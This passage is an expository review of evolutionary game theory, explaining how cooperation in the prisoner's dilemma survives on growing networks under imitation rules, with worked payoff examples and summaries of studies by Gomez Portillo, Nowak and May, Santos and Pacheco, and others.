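# Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma when players imitate one another and the network grows

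## What is the problem, and what are the rules of these models?

Evolutionary game theory studies how strategies spread through a population when individuals who do well leave more offspring or attract more imitators. One of its oldest problems is explaining cooperation. If helping lowers the helper's own payoff and everyone copies whoever does best, helpers ought to disappear. Many researchers have looked for an explanation in the structure of the population. They place the players on a network, let each one play only with its neighbours, and watch whether cooperators survive. In most of these models the network is built before the first game and never changes. In the late 2000s a few groups began to study how growth affects cooperation by letting new players keep arriving during the game, link to existing players, and start to play and copy.

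### Why defection wins when everyone meets everyone

Nearly all of this work uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In its simplest form, the donation game, a cooperator pays a cost c and the other player receives a benefit b, with b greater than c. A defector pays nothing and gives nothing. Each cell of the table shows what the player on the left earns.

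| Donation game | Neighbour cooperates | Neighbour defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator earns | b − c | −c |
| Defector earns | b | 0 |

With b = 3 and c = 1, two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn nothing, so both players do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. But whatever the other player does, a player earns c more by defecting than by cooperating. The game is one-shot, so players have no memory of earlier meetings and cannot reward or punish anyone later. Each player either cooperates with all its neighbours or defects against all of them until it copies another player.

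*Cost efficiency of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations* shows that when N players all play one another, a cooperator's average payoff is c + b/(N − 1) lower than a defector's. The second term arises because a cooperator cannot receive its own gift. The gap does not depend on the number of cooperators, so they earn less than defectors however many there are. In a population of 101 players with b = 3 and c = 1, for example, the gap is 1.03 whether five players cooperate or ninety.

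Copying turns this gap into a trend. The standard description is the replicator equation, which Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, use as their baseline. If x is the share of cooperators, and f_C and f_D are the payoffs of cooperators and defectors, then

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D).

In a large population playing the donation game, f_C = bx − c and f_D = bx, so f_C − f_D = −c. This gives dx/dt = −c·x(1 − x), which is negative for every x between 0 and 1, so cooperators die out from any starting share below 1. Average income, (b − c)x, falls to zero with them, even though every act of copying moved a player towards a higher payoff.

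### Two ways of writing the payoffs

Many of the best-known results on networks use a simpler payoff table, which Martin Nowak and Robert May introduced in 1992. Its only adjustable number is the temptation T, usually between 1 and 2.

| Weak prisoner's dilemma | Neighbour cooperates | Neighbour defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator earns | 1 | 0 |
| Defector earns | T | 0 |

*Coevolutionary games* (Perc and Szolnoki, 2009) explains why this game is called a weak prisoner's dilemma. In a true prisoner's dilemma, an exploited cooperator earns less than a defector who meets another defector, but here the two earn the same. Several papers write b for the temptation, which is a different quantity from the benefit b in the donation game.

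*Social efficiency deficit deciphers social dilemmas* measures two incentives to defect separately, namely how much a player gains by defecting against a cooperator and how much it loses by cooperating with a defector. In the donation game both equal c. In the weak game the gain is T − 1 and the loss is zero. When everyone meets everyone, defectors win the weak game too, but more slowly, because their payoff advantage is (T − 1)x, where x is the fraction of cooperators, and so it shrinks as cooperators become rare. In the donation game the advantage stays at c.

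A result stated in terms of T in the weak game does not translate into one stated in terms of the benefit-to-cost ratio, r = b/c, in the donation game. Dividing every payoff of the donation game by b − c makes mutual cooperation worth 1, as in the weak game. The temptation is then r/(r − 1), and an exploited cooperator earns −1/(r − 1). At r = 3, these are 1.5 and −0.5. A weak game with T = 1.5 has the same payoffs except that an exploited cooperator earns 0, and this difference can decide the outcome.

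Suppose cooperators fill one half of a square grid and defectors the other, with a straight border between them, and each player has eight neighbours. A cooperator on the border has five cooperating and three defecting neighbours, while a defector on the border has three cooperating neighbours. In the weak game at T = 1.5, the cooperator earns 5 and the defector 4.5, so a defector who copies its best-earning neighbour becomes a cooperator and the border moves in the cooperators' favour. In the donation game at r = 3, the three defecting neighbours reduce the cooperator's payoff by 1.5, to 3.5. The defector still earns 4.5, so it does not switch. EvoLudo, a site of interactive simulations, gives a rough condition for clusters of cooperators to survive on a lattice under a deterministic copying rule, which is that T < S + 5/3, where S is the payoff of the exploited cooperator. This condition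 is a rearrangement of the border comparison. It allows T up to about 1.67 in the weak game, but in the donation game it requires r above 4, which means a temptation below about 1.33.

The difference between the weak game and the donation game is larger for players with many links. A cooperator with fifty defecting neighbours earns 0 in the weak game and −50c in the donation game. *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks* (2014) compares both games on networks in which a few players hold a large share of the links, and reports far less cooperation in the donation game. A threshold in T therefore tends to overstate how well cooperators do, and results can be safely compared only when they come from the same game.

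### Networks and how they grow

A network consists of players and the links between them. The number of links a player has is its degree, and a player of very high degree is a hub. The degree distribution gives the share of players that have each degree. Every player on a square grid has the same degree, but degrees vary widely in networks of acquaintances or web pages.

Degree matters because in most of these models a player's success is its accumulated payoff, summed over the games with all its neighbours. In the donation game, a cooperator with k links, i of them to cooperators, earns bi − ck, and a defector in the same position earns bi. A hub surrounded mostly by cooperators can therefore earn many times what an ordinary player earns, whichever strategy it uses.

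Growing networks start from a handful of players, commonly all linked to one another. Each newcomer then adds a fixed number of links, m, and an attachment rule determines which existing players receive them. Under random attachment, every existing player is equally likely to receive a link. Older players still end up with more links because they have had more time to collect them. But the share of players with a given number of links, or degree, falls exponentially as the degree rises, and very large hubs do not appear.

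Under preferential attachment, a player's chance of receiving a link is proportional to the number of links they already have, called their degree. A player with twenty links is ten times as likely to receive the next one as a player with two, so players who gain links early tend to gain more. This produces a scale-free network, in which degrees follow a power law, meaning that the share of players with degree k falls as k raised to a fixed negative power. Gomez Portillo (2012), in *Cooperation and its evolution in growing systems with cultural reproduction*, gives the exponent as about 2.9, so doubling the degree cuts the share of players by a factor of roughly 7.5, whether from 10 to 20 links or from 100 to 200. With an exponential distribution, the second doubling would cut the share far more than the first.

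Both rules lead to the same average degree, close to 2m once the network is large, because each newcomer adds m links and every link has two ends. The rules differ in how unevenly they distribute links. In some models, newcomers choose whom to link to by payoff instead of degree, so the network's structure depends on the game.

### How players copy one another

After playing, a player compares itself with a neighbour and may take over that neighbour's strategy. Two rules dominate the literature on growing networks.

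Under proportional imitation the player picks one neighbour at random and copies it only if the neighbour earned more. If the player earned P₁ and the neighbour P₂, the probability of copying is

p = (P₂ − P₁) / (k·D) when P₂ is greater than P₁, and 0 otherwise.

Here k is the larger of the two degrees, and D is the largest gap a single game can produce, which is b + c in the donation game and T in the weak game. The divisor keeps p between 0 and 1. *On the Imitation Strategy for Games on Graphs* (2011) reports that rules of this type are optimal among imitation rules, for both the individual and the population. When everyone plays everyone, the rule also gives the same outcome as the replicator equation, as Roca and colleagues confirmed by simulation.

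In a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, a defector with four links, one of them to a cooperator, earns 2. If that cooperator has seven links, six of them to other cooperators, it earns 2 × 6 − 7 = 5. If the defector picks this cooperator, it copies the cooperator's strategy with probability 3/(7 × 3) = 1/7, or about 14 per cent. If the cooperator picks the defector instead, it keeps its own strategy, because a player under this rule never copies a neighbour who earned less.

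The Fermi rule, which takes its name from a formula in statistical physics, also starts with a random neighbour but allows mistakes:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(P₂ − P₁))).

The parameter β is the selection intensity, which sets how strongly payoffs affect copying. In the same pair, the defector earning 2 copies the cooperator earning 5 with probability p = 0.95 when β = 1. When β = 0.1, this probability falls to 0.57, and the cooperator would copy the defector with probability 0.43. When β = 0, players copy with probability 0.5 whatever the payoffs. As β becomes very large, the probability of copying approaches 1 for a neighbour who earns more and 0 for one who earns less.

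These rules respond differently when the payoffs are rescaled. Doubling b and c doubles the gap between the two players from 3 to 6. Proportional imitation still gives 1/7, because its divisor also doubles, but the Fermi rule at β = 0.1 now gives 0.65. Values of β from two papers are therefore comparable only if the payoffs are on the same scale. Perc and Szolnoki raise a related problem for networks with hubs, where accumulated payoffs vary widely. The same value of β makes copying nearly random between two players of low degree and nearly certain when one of the pair is a hub. With β = 0.1, a gap of 60 gives a probability above 0.99. Perc and Szolnoki therefore prefer proportional imitation on such networks, though it has no setting for how noisy the copying is.

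Under both rules, the player who makes the comparison is the one who may change strategy. Takesue (2017), in *Effects of updating rules on the coevolving prisoner's dilemma*, found that if this player instead imposes its strategy on the neighbour, the outcome can change from cooperation to defection, at least when players also switch partners.

### Play, copy, add newcomers

*Evolutionary game dynamics in a growing structured population* (Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues, 2009) shows most clearly the order of events in a growing model. The model begins with three players, all linked and all using the same strategy. In each round, every player plays the donation game with all its neighbours and adds up its payoff. Then every player simultaneously picks a random neighbour and applies the Fermi rule, so nobody reacts to a change made in the same round. Newcomers arrive between rounds.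 Each draws its first strategy at random, forms two links, and takes part from the next round on.

When players only copy one another, a strategy that has died out cannot return. The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* calls the replicator equation non-innovative because it has the same property. In a growing population, a newcomer can bring back a lost strategy. In some models, including this one, newcomers cooperate or defect with equal probability, while in others they always defect.

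The outcome also depends a good deal on how many newcomers arrive between two rounds of copying. Researchers write this pace in at least three ways.

| Notation | Meaning | Value for ten newcomers per round |
|---|---|---|
| τ (Poncela and colleagues) | Rounds of play per newcomer | τ = 0.1 |
| n (Gomez Portillo) | Fraction by which the population grows between two rounds of copying | n = 0.01 in a population of 1,000 |
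| τ_D/τ_T (some models of payoff-based attachment) | Time between rounds of copying divided by time between arrivals | τ_D/τ_T = 10 |

Growth is slow when τ is large and fast when n or τ_D/τ_T is large. If τ is fixed, the same number of newcomers arrives in every round, so they become a smaller and smaller fraction of the population. If Gomez Portillo's n is fixed, newcomers remain the same fraction of the population, which therefore grows exponentially. For example, at n = 0.01, ten players arrive per round when the population is 1,000, and a hundred when it is 10,000.

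### What the static networks had shown

Three results on static networks prompted the interest in growth. In 1992 Nowak and May put the weak game on a square lattice. May describes the set-up in *Necessity and Chance*. Each site plays its eight neighbours and itself, and in the next round it goes to whichever player in that neighbourhood scored highest. A cooperator on a straight border earns 6, including 1 from the game with itself, and the defector opposite earns 3T, so cooperators advance if T is below 2. A defector at the corner of a block of defectors has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5T. The cooperators further out, whose neighbours all cooperate, earn 9, so defectors advance at corners if T is above 1.8.

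When the payoff for defecting against a cooperator is between 1.8 and 2, clusters of cooperators and defectors both grow, collide and break up in patterns that never settle, yet the share of cooperators hovers around 0.318 from almost any starting arrangement. If everyone played everyone, the share would go to zero. Nowak and May had shown that cooperators can survive without memory or reputation as long as their neighbours stay mostly the same from one round to the next. Roca and colleagues found that when players do something other than copy their best neighbour, the benefit of stable neighbours is much less robust than the field had assumed.

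Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco studied the game on scale-free networks in 2005, using accumulated payoffs and proportional imitation. *Does the scale-free topology favor the emergence of cooperation?*, a critical reply to their paper, reports that they found cooperation to be the dominant strategy across the whole range of temptations they examined, but argues that this result depends strongly on how players update. Perc and Szolnoki attribute the effect mainly to the unevenness of the degrees. This is plausible because, in the weak game, a cooperating hub with a hundred links, half of them to cooperators, earns 50, while a defector with two links can earn at most 2T, which is never more than 4. Neighbours who compare themselves with the hub therefore tend to copy it. Santos and Pacheco built their networks by growth and preferential attachment, but play began only after growth had finished,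 a detail that became important later.

The third result is a formula. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (2006), asked whether a single cooperator, dropped at random into a population of N defectors, has a better chance of eventually taking over than it would by luck alone. With no selection the chance is 1/N, so selection favours cooperation if this fixation probability is above 1/N. They considered the donation game under weak selection, where payoffs nudge a player's prospects only slightly. In their main model a random player dies and its neighbours compete for the empty place, with odds in proportion to their fitness. The answer is that cooperation is favoured if

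b/c > k,

where k is the number of neighbours each player has.

Suppose a cooperator and a defector compete for the empty place. Because strategies spread locally, cooperators tend to sit next to cooperators, and the calculation shows that the competing cooperator has on average exactly one more cooperating neighbour than the competing defector. This neighbour adds b to the cooperator's payoff, while helping all k neighbours costs it ck. The cooperator therefore has the higher average payoff if b exceeds ck.

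The derivation is exact for a ring of players. For other regular networks it relies on an approximation, which Ohtsuki and colleagues checked with a million simulation runs per setting, at population sizes of 100 and 500 and degrees from 2 to 10. The rule held well as a necessary condition but not quite as a sufficient one. It fitted scale-free networks, where k is the average degree, slightly less well than random ones. The rule also depends on how strategies spread. If a random player either keeps its strategy or imitates a neighbour, in proportion to fitness, the requirement rises to b/c > k + 2. If a successful player is chosen first and its offspring replaces a random neighbour, selection never favours cooperation. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) extends this work to networks whose links differ in strength, provided each player's link strengths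 add up to the same total, and replaces k with an "effective degree".

The rule makes cooperation harder in well-connected populations. A network that grows with two links per newcomer has an average degree of about 4, so the benefit must be more than four times the cost. With ten links per newcomer, the benefit must exceed twenty times the cost. Gomez Portillo considers such ratios too high to explain the cooperation found in nature, and attributes part of the problem to the starting point of the static models.

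Such a model begins with a large network whose links are all in place. Each player cooperates or defects with equal probability, so defectors start in about half the positions, including hubs. Real cooperative groups, such as many-celled organisms, anthills and human societies, instead begin with one or a few members and add others over time. According to Gomez Portillo, cooperators make up more than half of such a group at every stage. The harder test may therefore be whether a small cooperative group can keep cooperating as it takes in strangers, some or all of whom defect.

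## How does a cluster of cooperators withstand a defector?

A newcomer who defects earns b from every cooperator it links to and contributes nothing. Its neighbours are likely to copy it if it earns more than they do, so the outcome depends first on who earns more at the new link. *Building Cooperative Networks* (Gomez Portillo, 2012) analyses this for a newcomer with a single link.

### A newcomer with one link

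Suppose the newcomer links to a cooperator who already has k neighbours, all of them cooperators. The cooperator now receives k benefits and pays k + 1 costs, so it earns kb − (k + 1)c, while the newcomer earns b. The cooperator earns more if

r > (k + 1)/(k − 1).

The benefit-to-cost ratio r has to exceed 3 with two cooperating neighbours, 2 with three, 1.5 with five and 1.2 with eleven.

For example, if b = 3, c = 1 and k = 3, the cooperator earns 5 and the newcomer 3. Under proportional imitation, the cooperator never copies the newcomer. The newcomer can compare itself only with the cooperator, and copies it with probability 2/(4 × 4) = 1/8 in each round, so it switches after about eight rounds on average. Under the Fermi rule with β = 1, the newcomer switches with probability 0.88 per round, but the cooperator also copies the newcomer in about 3 per cent of rounds, so the condition makes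 cooperation the more likely outcome but does not guarantee it.

A chain of cooperators always falls to a defector that joins at its end. The cooperator there has only one cooperating neighbour, so it earns b − 2c, which is less than the defector's b at any r. Once it has switched, the next cooperator also has one cooperating and one defecting neighbour, and again earns 2c less than the defector beside it. Defection therefore spreads to the other end of the chain, and under proportional imitation no defector switches back, because none has a cooperating neighbour that earns more than it does. If one more link joined the two ends into a ring, every member would have two cooperating neighbours, and the ring would withstand the same defector at any r above 3.

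These thresholds also appear in simulations. Gomez Portillo (2013), in *Towards a model of the human society*, grew networks to 10,000 players, adding two links with each newcomer, only one of which had to connect to the newcomer. The share of cooperators rose in small steps at r = 2, the threshold for k = 3, and at r = 3, the threshold for k = 2. His players used a different copying rule, considering all their neighbours at once, but a defector with only one neighbour makes the same comparison under either rule.

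### Several links, several defectors

In most growing models a newcomer brings m links. If all of them go to cooperators, it earns mb, and extending Gomez Portillo's calculation by hand gives

r > (k + 1)/(k − m),

provided that k is larger than m. If k is m or less, the cooperator earns less than the newcomer at any r.

| Cooperating neighbours (k) | r needed, m = 1 | r needed, m = 2 | r needed, m = 4 |
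|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | no r is enough | no r is enough |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | no r is enough |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2 | 6 |
| 11 | 1.2 | 1.33 | 1.71 |

The average player in a large grown network has about 2m links. For a cooperator with 2m cooperating neighbours, the condition becomes r > 2 + 1/m, so the threshold is never above 3 however many links newcomers bring. On a static network, the rule b/c > k would require a ratio above 2m. Gomez Portillo uses a similar rough argument to explain why the critical ratio in his simulations hardly depends on m. But a player who joined recently may have only m links, and a newcomer who defects always earns more than such a player. Some cooperators in a growing network are therefore open to invasion at any r.

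Several defectors can also link to the same cooperator before anyone copies. If j of them do, the cooperator incurs j extra costs and needs r > (k + j)/(k − m). With k = 5 and m = 2, r must exceed 2 to withstand one defector and 3 to withstand four. The pace of arrivals matters partly because slow growth gives earlier defectors time to switch to cooperation before new ones arrive.

The condition is simpler in the weak prisoner's dilemma, where a cooperator loses nothing to a defecting neighbour. The cooperator earns k and the newcomer earns mT, so the cooperator stays ahead if

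k > mT.

Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2008), in *Complex cooperative networks from evolutionary preferential attachment*, give this condition for a cluster of cooperators to keep growing even when defectors attach to it. With T = 1.5 and m = 2, four cooperating neighbours are enough. Gómez-Gardeñes, Campillo and colleagues, in *Dynamical Organization of Cooperation in Complex Topologies*, state more generally that a cluster in any network is stable if no member with k cooperating neighbours is next to a defector with more than k/T cooperating neighbours. They note that links among the cooperators, which close loops in the cluster, raise k for the cooperators they join.

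Dividing the donation game's payoffs by b − c, as before, puts the donation and weak games on the same scale, and the donation condition becomes k > mT + j(T − 1). If T is no more than 2, a cooperator with one defecting neighbour needs at most one more cooperating neighbour in the donation game than in the weak game. With twenty defecting neighbours and T = 1.5, it needs ten more.

### Defectors who spread lose their income

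Even when a new defector converts a neighbour, the invasion may not last, because a defector's payoff depends on its cooperating neighbours and falls each time one of them copies it.

Suppose b = 3 and c = 1, and a newcomer defects and links to two cooperators, A and B. A has two other neighbours, both cooperators, and B has ten. The newcomer earns 6, A earns 3 and B earns 19. If A copies the newcomer, the newcomer's earnings drop to 3, because only B still cooperates with it. B still earns 19, so the newcomer is now more likely to copy B. A, as a defector, earns 6 from its two other neighbours. If each of these has eight further cooperating neighbours, each earns 15, so they keep cooperating and A may copy one of them. The newcomer and A can switch back and forth for a while, but under proportional imitation neither B nor A's other neighbours ever switch, and sooner or later everyone cooperates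 again.

Gomez Portillo describes the same sequence in large growing networks above the critical ratio. Defection spreads through players with few links, stops when it reaches cooperators with enough links, and then retreats as the defectors' payoffs fall. Cooperation tends to spread back from well-linked players to poorly linked ones. In the simulations in *Hierarchical invasion of cooperation in complex networks* (2017), the vast majority of defectors who became cooperators by imitation copied a player with more links than they had.

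Li, Wu and colleagues (2009), in *Prisoner's dilemma in structured scale-free networks*, analysed a cooperating hub linked to a defecting one. Every other player is a leaf, linked only to one of the hubs, and cooperates at first. If each hub has 49 leaves and T = 1.5 in the weak game, the defecting hub earns 75 in the first round and the cooperating hub earns 49. The cooperating hub compares itself with the defecting one only once in fifty rounds on average, and then copies it with probability 0.35. The defecting hub's leaves have no other neighbour and copy it immediately. From the next round the defecting hub therefore earns only 1.5, while the cooperating hub still earns 49. The defecting hub then copies the cooperating one after about eighty rounds on average.

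When a hub returns to cooperation, its leaves do not necessarily follow. If they all still defect, the hub earns 1 from the other hub and each leaf earns 1.5 from the returning hub, so the hub may well switch back to defection. It needs at least two cooperating neighbours to earn more than its leaves, which is the condition k > mT again with m = 1. In the simulations by Li and colleagues, leaves also copied one another at random with probability 0.1. This would supply the missing cooperators, and cooperation did return to the whole star.

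A hub returning to cooperation does much worse in the donation game, because it donates on all fifty of its links. At r = 3 it needs 18 cooperating neighbours before it earns more than a defecting leaf. This fits Gomez Portillo's observation that a cooperative network needs a very high r to recover if a well-linked player spontaneously starts to defect. Newcomers are less dangerous because they start with few links.

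### When an invasion does not reverse

Cooperation can recover only if there are well-linked cooperators whom the invasion cannot reach and a path by which others can copy them. Gomez Portillo lists three cases in which recovery fails. If r is below the critical ratio, newcomers can invade the whole network. If too many newcomers arrive between rounds of copying, defectors join faster than existing defectors switch to cooperation. If the population is small, one local invasion can cover all of it, and newcomers have about as many links as everyone else. For example, when m founders are all linked to one another and the first newcomer links to all of them, the newcomer has m cooperating neighbours and each founder has only m − 1, so the newcomer earns more than any founder at any r.

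A hub's recovery also depends on who its neighbours are. Li and colleagues consider a cooperating hub and a defecting hub connected through a single player with no other links. When this player cooperates, it earns 1 from the cooperating hub, while the defecting hub earns T from it and therefore never has a neighbour that earns more than it does. The player in the middle switches back and forth, and the defecting hub remains a defector. They offer this example to explain their simulations on networks whose newcomers link only to a small, changing set of active players. This growth rule produces the same power law as ordinary preferential attachment but leaves the hubs far apart, with an average of over a hundred players between two hubs of at least fifty links. In simulations with an average degree of 8 and T = 2, cooperation disappeared on these networks, while about 40 per cent of players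 cooperated on ordinary scale-free ones.

Links between hubs can also spread defection. Nath, Sinha and Roy (2021), in *Scale-free networks may not necessarily witness cooperation*, rewired scale-free networks of 1,024 players while keeping every player's degree the same. Cooperation was highest when hubs were moderately likely to be neighbours, and very low when they linked mainly to one another. In a small example with two hubs, the defecting hub earned more, and its cooperating neighbour copied it with probability 0.207 when it compared their payoffs. In the simulations, half the players, chosen at random, defected from the start, so many hubs did too. The danger should be smaller in a growing network where the hubs are old cooperators and the defectors are recent arrivals.

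A defecting hub can also last for a long time if new cooperators keep linking to it. Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2009), in *Cooperative scale-free networks despite the presence of defector hubs*, found that this can happen when newcomers prefer to link to successful players, because the cooperators among them can make up for the neighbours the hub has converted to defection.

Both defences rely on accumulated payoffs. If players compared their average payoff per link instead, a defecting newcomer linked only to cooperators would earn b, while a cooperator could earn at most b − c, however many cooperating neighbours it had. *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks* (2007) reports that with average payoffs, cooperators still reach the hubs but often lose them to defectors.

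### Grouping together and unequal degrees

In these examples, having cooperators as neighbours and having many neighbours both raise a cooperator's payoff. Explanations of cooperation on networks often emphasise the number of neighbours. Miller and Knowles (2016), in *A Minimal Model for the Emergence of Cooperation in Randomly Growing Networks*, isolate the effect of having cooperators as neighbours with an example in which every player has four links and only the cooperators' positions change. They use the weak game with T = 2. The last two columns of the table apply the same arrangements to the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, when half the players cooperate.

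| Arrangement | Cooperator, weak game | Defector, weak game | Cooperator, donation game | Defector, donation game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed: everyone has two cooperating and two defecting neighbours | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Surrounded: everyone's neighbours all use the other strategy | 0 | 8 | −4 | 12 |
| Together: everyone's neighbours all use the same strategy | 4 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

In the donation game, the average payoff is 4 in all three arrangements because each cooperator adds 4(b − c) to the total regardless of its position, which only determines who receives the benefit. Grouping helps cooperators even when all players have the same degree, as Nowak and May had already shown on a square lattice.

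Unequal degrees on their own favour neither strategy, since a hub gains from its many links whether it cooperates or defects. But when neighbours copy a hub, its payoff rises if it cooperates and falls if it defects. Unequal degrees therefore help cooperators by letting them group around a hub. Miller and Knowles likewise argue that cooperation cannot emerge on any network without some process that brings cooperators together.

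Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations*, found that on static networks, random long-range links make it easier for defectors to invade by breaking up compact groups of cooperators, but unequal degrees more than offset this effect. Cooperation did better still when they kept the links that preferential attachment creates between old, well-linked players, which partly restore the grouping among the hubs. Together with the results of Nath and colleagues, this suggests that some links between hubs help cooperation but too many hurt it.

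The clusters also differ between scale-free and random networks. Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues simulated the weak game on static networks of 4,000 players with an average degree of 4, and picked out the players who never stopped cooperating once the population had settled. On scale-free networks, these players always formed one cluster that contained the hubs. On random networks, where degrees vary much less, they split into several clusters as T rose, and more of them had neighbours who switched strategy.

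Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos (2012) report in *From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks* that cooperators and defectors tend to coexist in networks with equal degrees, while unequal degrees push the population towards coordination, where a strategy tends to spread once it is common enough. A group that already consists mostly of cooperators when hubs begin to form should therefore have an advantage over one that starts with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors.

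## Can cooperation last if every newcomer defects?

A cluster that can win back one defector may still collapse if defectors keep joining. In 2012 Gomez Portillo published two papers on this case, *Cooperation and its evolution in growing systems with cultural reproduction* and *Building Cooperative Networks*. Both begin with a population of cooperators and add newcomers who all defect, which he regards as the worst conditions a cooperative population has to resist. Newcomers choose their neighbours without regard to payoffs, so the game does not affect the network's shape.

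### How the population grows

A simulation in the first paper runs as follows.

1. A network grows from a handful of players to 5,000, and all of them cooperate.
2. Newcomers join one after another. Each one defects and links to m existing players, whom it picks either at random or by preferential attachment.
3. When the population has grown by a fixed fraction n, every player plays the donation game with all its neighbours and adds up its payoffs.
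4. All players then apply the Fermi rule simultaneously, each to one randomly chosen neighbour.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the share of cooperators settles.

The network starts with 5,000 players so that its hubs have time to form before the first defector arrives, although Gomez Portillo later found that a much smaller group is enough.

If n = 0.001, five defectors join before the first round of copying, and the population doubles after about 700 rounds. By then 5,000 defectors have joined the 5,000 founders. If nobody changed strategy, the share of cooperators would have fallen to a half. A share close to 1 therefore means that cooperators have converted nearly all the newcomers.

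The test favors defection. New defectors keep arriving, so the whole population can never cooperate for long, but if the last cooperator switches to defecting, cooperation is gone for good because no newcomer can bring it back.

### A sharp threshold

Gomez Portillo averaged 100 runs for each combination of settings and always found a critical value, r_c, of the benefit-to-cost ratio r at which the outcome changes abruptly. Below r_c, defection spreads from the newcomers through the whole network. Above r_c, almost everyone cooperates, and the few defectors are mostly players with very few links. Defectors do the least harm there, because they can exploit only the cooperators they are linked to. The threshold stays the same as the population grows beyond 5,000 players, so it does not depend on when the simulation stops.

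If r drops below the threshold, defection starts to spread, but cooperation recovers if r rises again before defection reaches the hubs. *Cooperation and its emergence in growing systems with cultural reproduction* (Gomez Portillo, 2011), an earlier version of the first paper, adds that everyone ends up cooperating if newcomers stop arriving and players go on copying.

The threshold is much lower under preferential attachment than under random attachment. In a scale-free network, a player with few links is more likely to be next to a hub, and the hubs are cooperators surrounded by cooperators. Suppose b = 2.5, c = 1 and m = 4. A newcomer who defects against four cooperators earns 10. A neighbour with eight other neighbours, all cooperators, earns 11, while a hub with fifty such neighbours earns 74. Under the Fermi rule, the probability of imitation rises with the difference in payoff, so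 the newcomer is more likely to switch to cooperation after comparing itself with the hub.

Stronger selection lowers the threshold for a related reason. When β is small, a newcomer is little more likely than chance to copy a neighbour unless the neighbour's payoff is much higher than its own. With b = 3, c = 1 and β = 0.01, a newcomer with four links has a 0.51 probability of copying a neighbour with eight other cooperating neighbours, and a 0.87 probability of copying a hub with a hundred.

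Gomez Portillo concludes that for any selection intensity β, some ratio r is high enough for cooperation to last. If c stays at 1, raising b widens the payoff gaps between players, which can make up for a small β. But the claim cannot extend to β = 0, because copying then ignores payoffs, and a steady supply of defectors will eventually overwhelm any group of cooperators, whatever the value of r.

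Gomez Portillo attributes the low thresholds to growth, which keeps cooperators in the majority at every stage and gives them the best-linked positions. *Influence of initial distributions on robust cooperation in evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma*, an independent study of static networks, supports the importance of position. It compares scale-free networks that start with cooperators and defectors placed at random, with defectors on the hubs, and with cooperators on the hubs. Cooperation was much more robust, and spread faster, when cooperators started on the hubs. In Gomez Portillo's model, cooperators hold the hubs without being placed there, because the oldest players have the most links and are cooperators.

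He obtained much the same result when players updated one at a time instead of all at once. Proportional imitation gave results similar to those of the Fermi rule under strong selection. He used proportional imitation in *Building Cooperative Networks*, which looks more closely at how the threshold depends on the number of links.

### Why the number of links hardly matters

In *Building Cooperative Networks*, populations grow to 10,000 players. Under preferential attachment, the critical ratio is about 2.9 and almost the same for every average degree. In the first paper, Gomez Portillo also raised m as high as 32, and the threshold did not change significantly.

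*Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks* reports that in static networks, by contrast, cooperation declines as the average degree rises when players add up their payoffs. The average degree is 64 when m = 32, so the rule b/c > k from Ohtsuki and colleagues would require a ratio above 64, more than twenty times the ratio that Gomez Portillo found. The comparison is rough, because that rule concerns a single cooperator among defectors under weak selection, while his populations start with only cooperators.

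Gomez Portillo explains the constant threshold by comparing incomes. If nearly everyone cooperates, a defecting newcomer with m links earns mb. The average player has about 2m links, so the average cooperator earns about 2m(b − c). Doubling m doubles both incomes, so it doesn't change which is larger.

He uses this argument only to explain why m drops out, but it also yields a number. The average cooperator earns more than the newcomer if

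2m(b − c) > mb, which simplifies to r > 2.

If we also count what the cooperator loses on its link to the newcomer, the condition becomes r > 2 + 1/m, as calculated earlier for a cooperator with 2m cooperating neighbours. The threshold is then 2.25 for m = 4 and 2.03 for m = 32. The argument therefore explains why the threshold hardly depends on the number of links, but it predicts a value well below the 2.9 in the simulations.

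Part of the discrepancy arises because a few hubs in a scale-free network pull up the average number of links, so most players have fewer than the average. If the exponent of the power law is rounded to 3, the share of players with at least k links is about (m/k)², so a quarter of the players have 2m links or more and half have fewer than about 1.4m.

A cooperator whose k neighbours all cooperate earns k(b − c), ignoring the cost of the new link, so it earns more than the newcomer if k is above m·r/(r − 1). The chance that a newcomer's link leads to such a cooperator depends on the degree distribution. It is about 1 − 1/r under preferential attachment, where newcomers favour well-linked players, and about e^(−1/(r − 1)) under random attachment, where degrees follow an exponential distribution. The table applies these formulas, which are most accurate when m is large.

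| Ratio r | Links a cooperator needs to earn more than the newcomer | Chance under preferential attachment | Chance under random attachment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2m | 50% | 37% |
| 2.5 | 1.67m | 60% | 51% |
| 2.9 | 1.53m | 66% | 59% |
| 3.5 | 1.4m | 71% | 67% |

The number of links again cancels out, which supports Gomez Portillo's conclusion without relying on the average player. The calculation also agrees with his finding that random attachment requires a higher ratio, where r would have to be about 3.4 to give a newcomer's link the same 66 per cent chance of reaching a stronger cooperator.

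The calculation does not explain why the threshold lies where about two thirds of the links reach a stronger cooperator, rather than half or three quarters. It covers only a newcomer's first round, when all the newcomer's neighbours still cooperate. Some weaker neighbours then copy the newcomer, and whether the population recovers depends on whether the hubs get them to return to cooperating. The value 2.9 comes from simulations, and nobody has derived it yet.

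### Newcomers who bring only one link

If both incomes grow with m, a population could do better by keeping the newcomer's income small. In the first paper, Gomez Portillo remarked that newcomers forming all their links at once is unrealistic. He suggested that if they formed links one at a time, defectors would often face a round of copying while they still had few links and little income, and would be more likely to switch.

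*Building Cooperative Networks* tests a version of this idea called Model A. The network still gains m links with every newcomer, but the newcomer makes only one of them, by preferential attachment. Each of the other m − 1 links connects a randomly chosen player with a player chosen by preferential attachment. The network is still scale-free, with an average degree close to 2m, but some players have fewer than m links, which never happens under ordinary preferential attachment.

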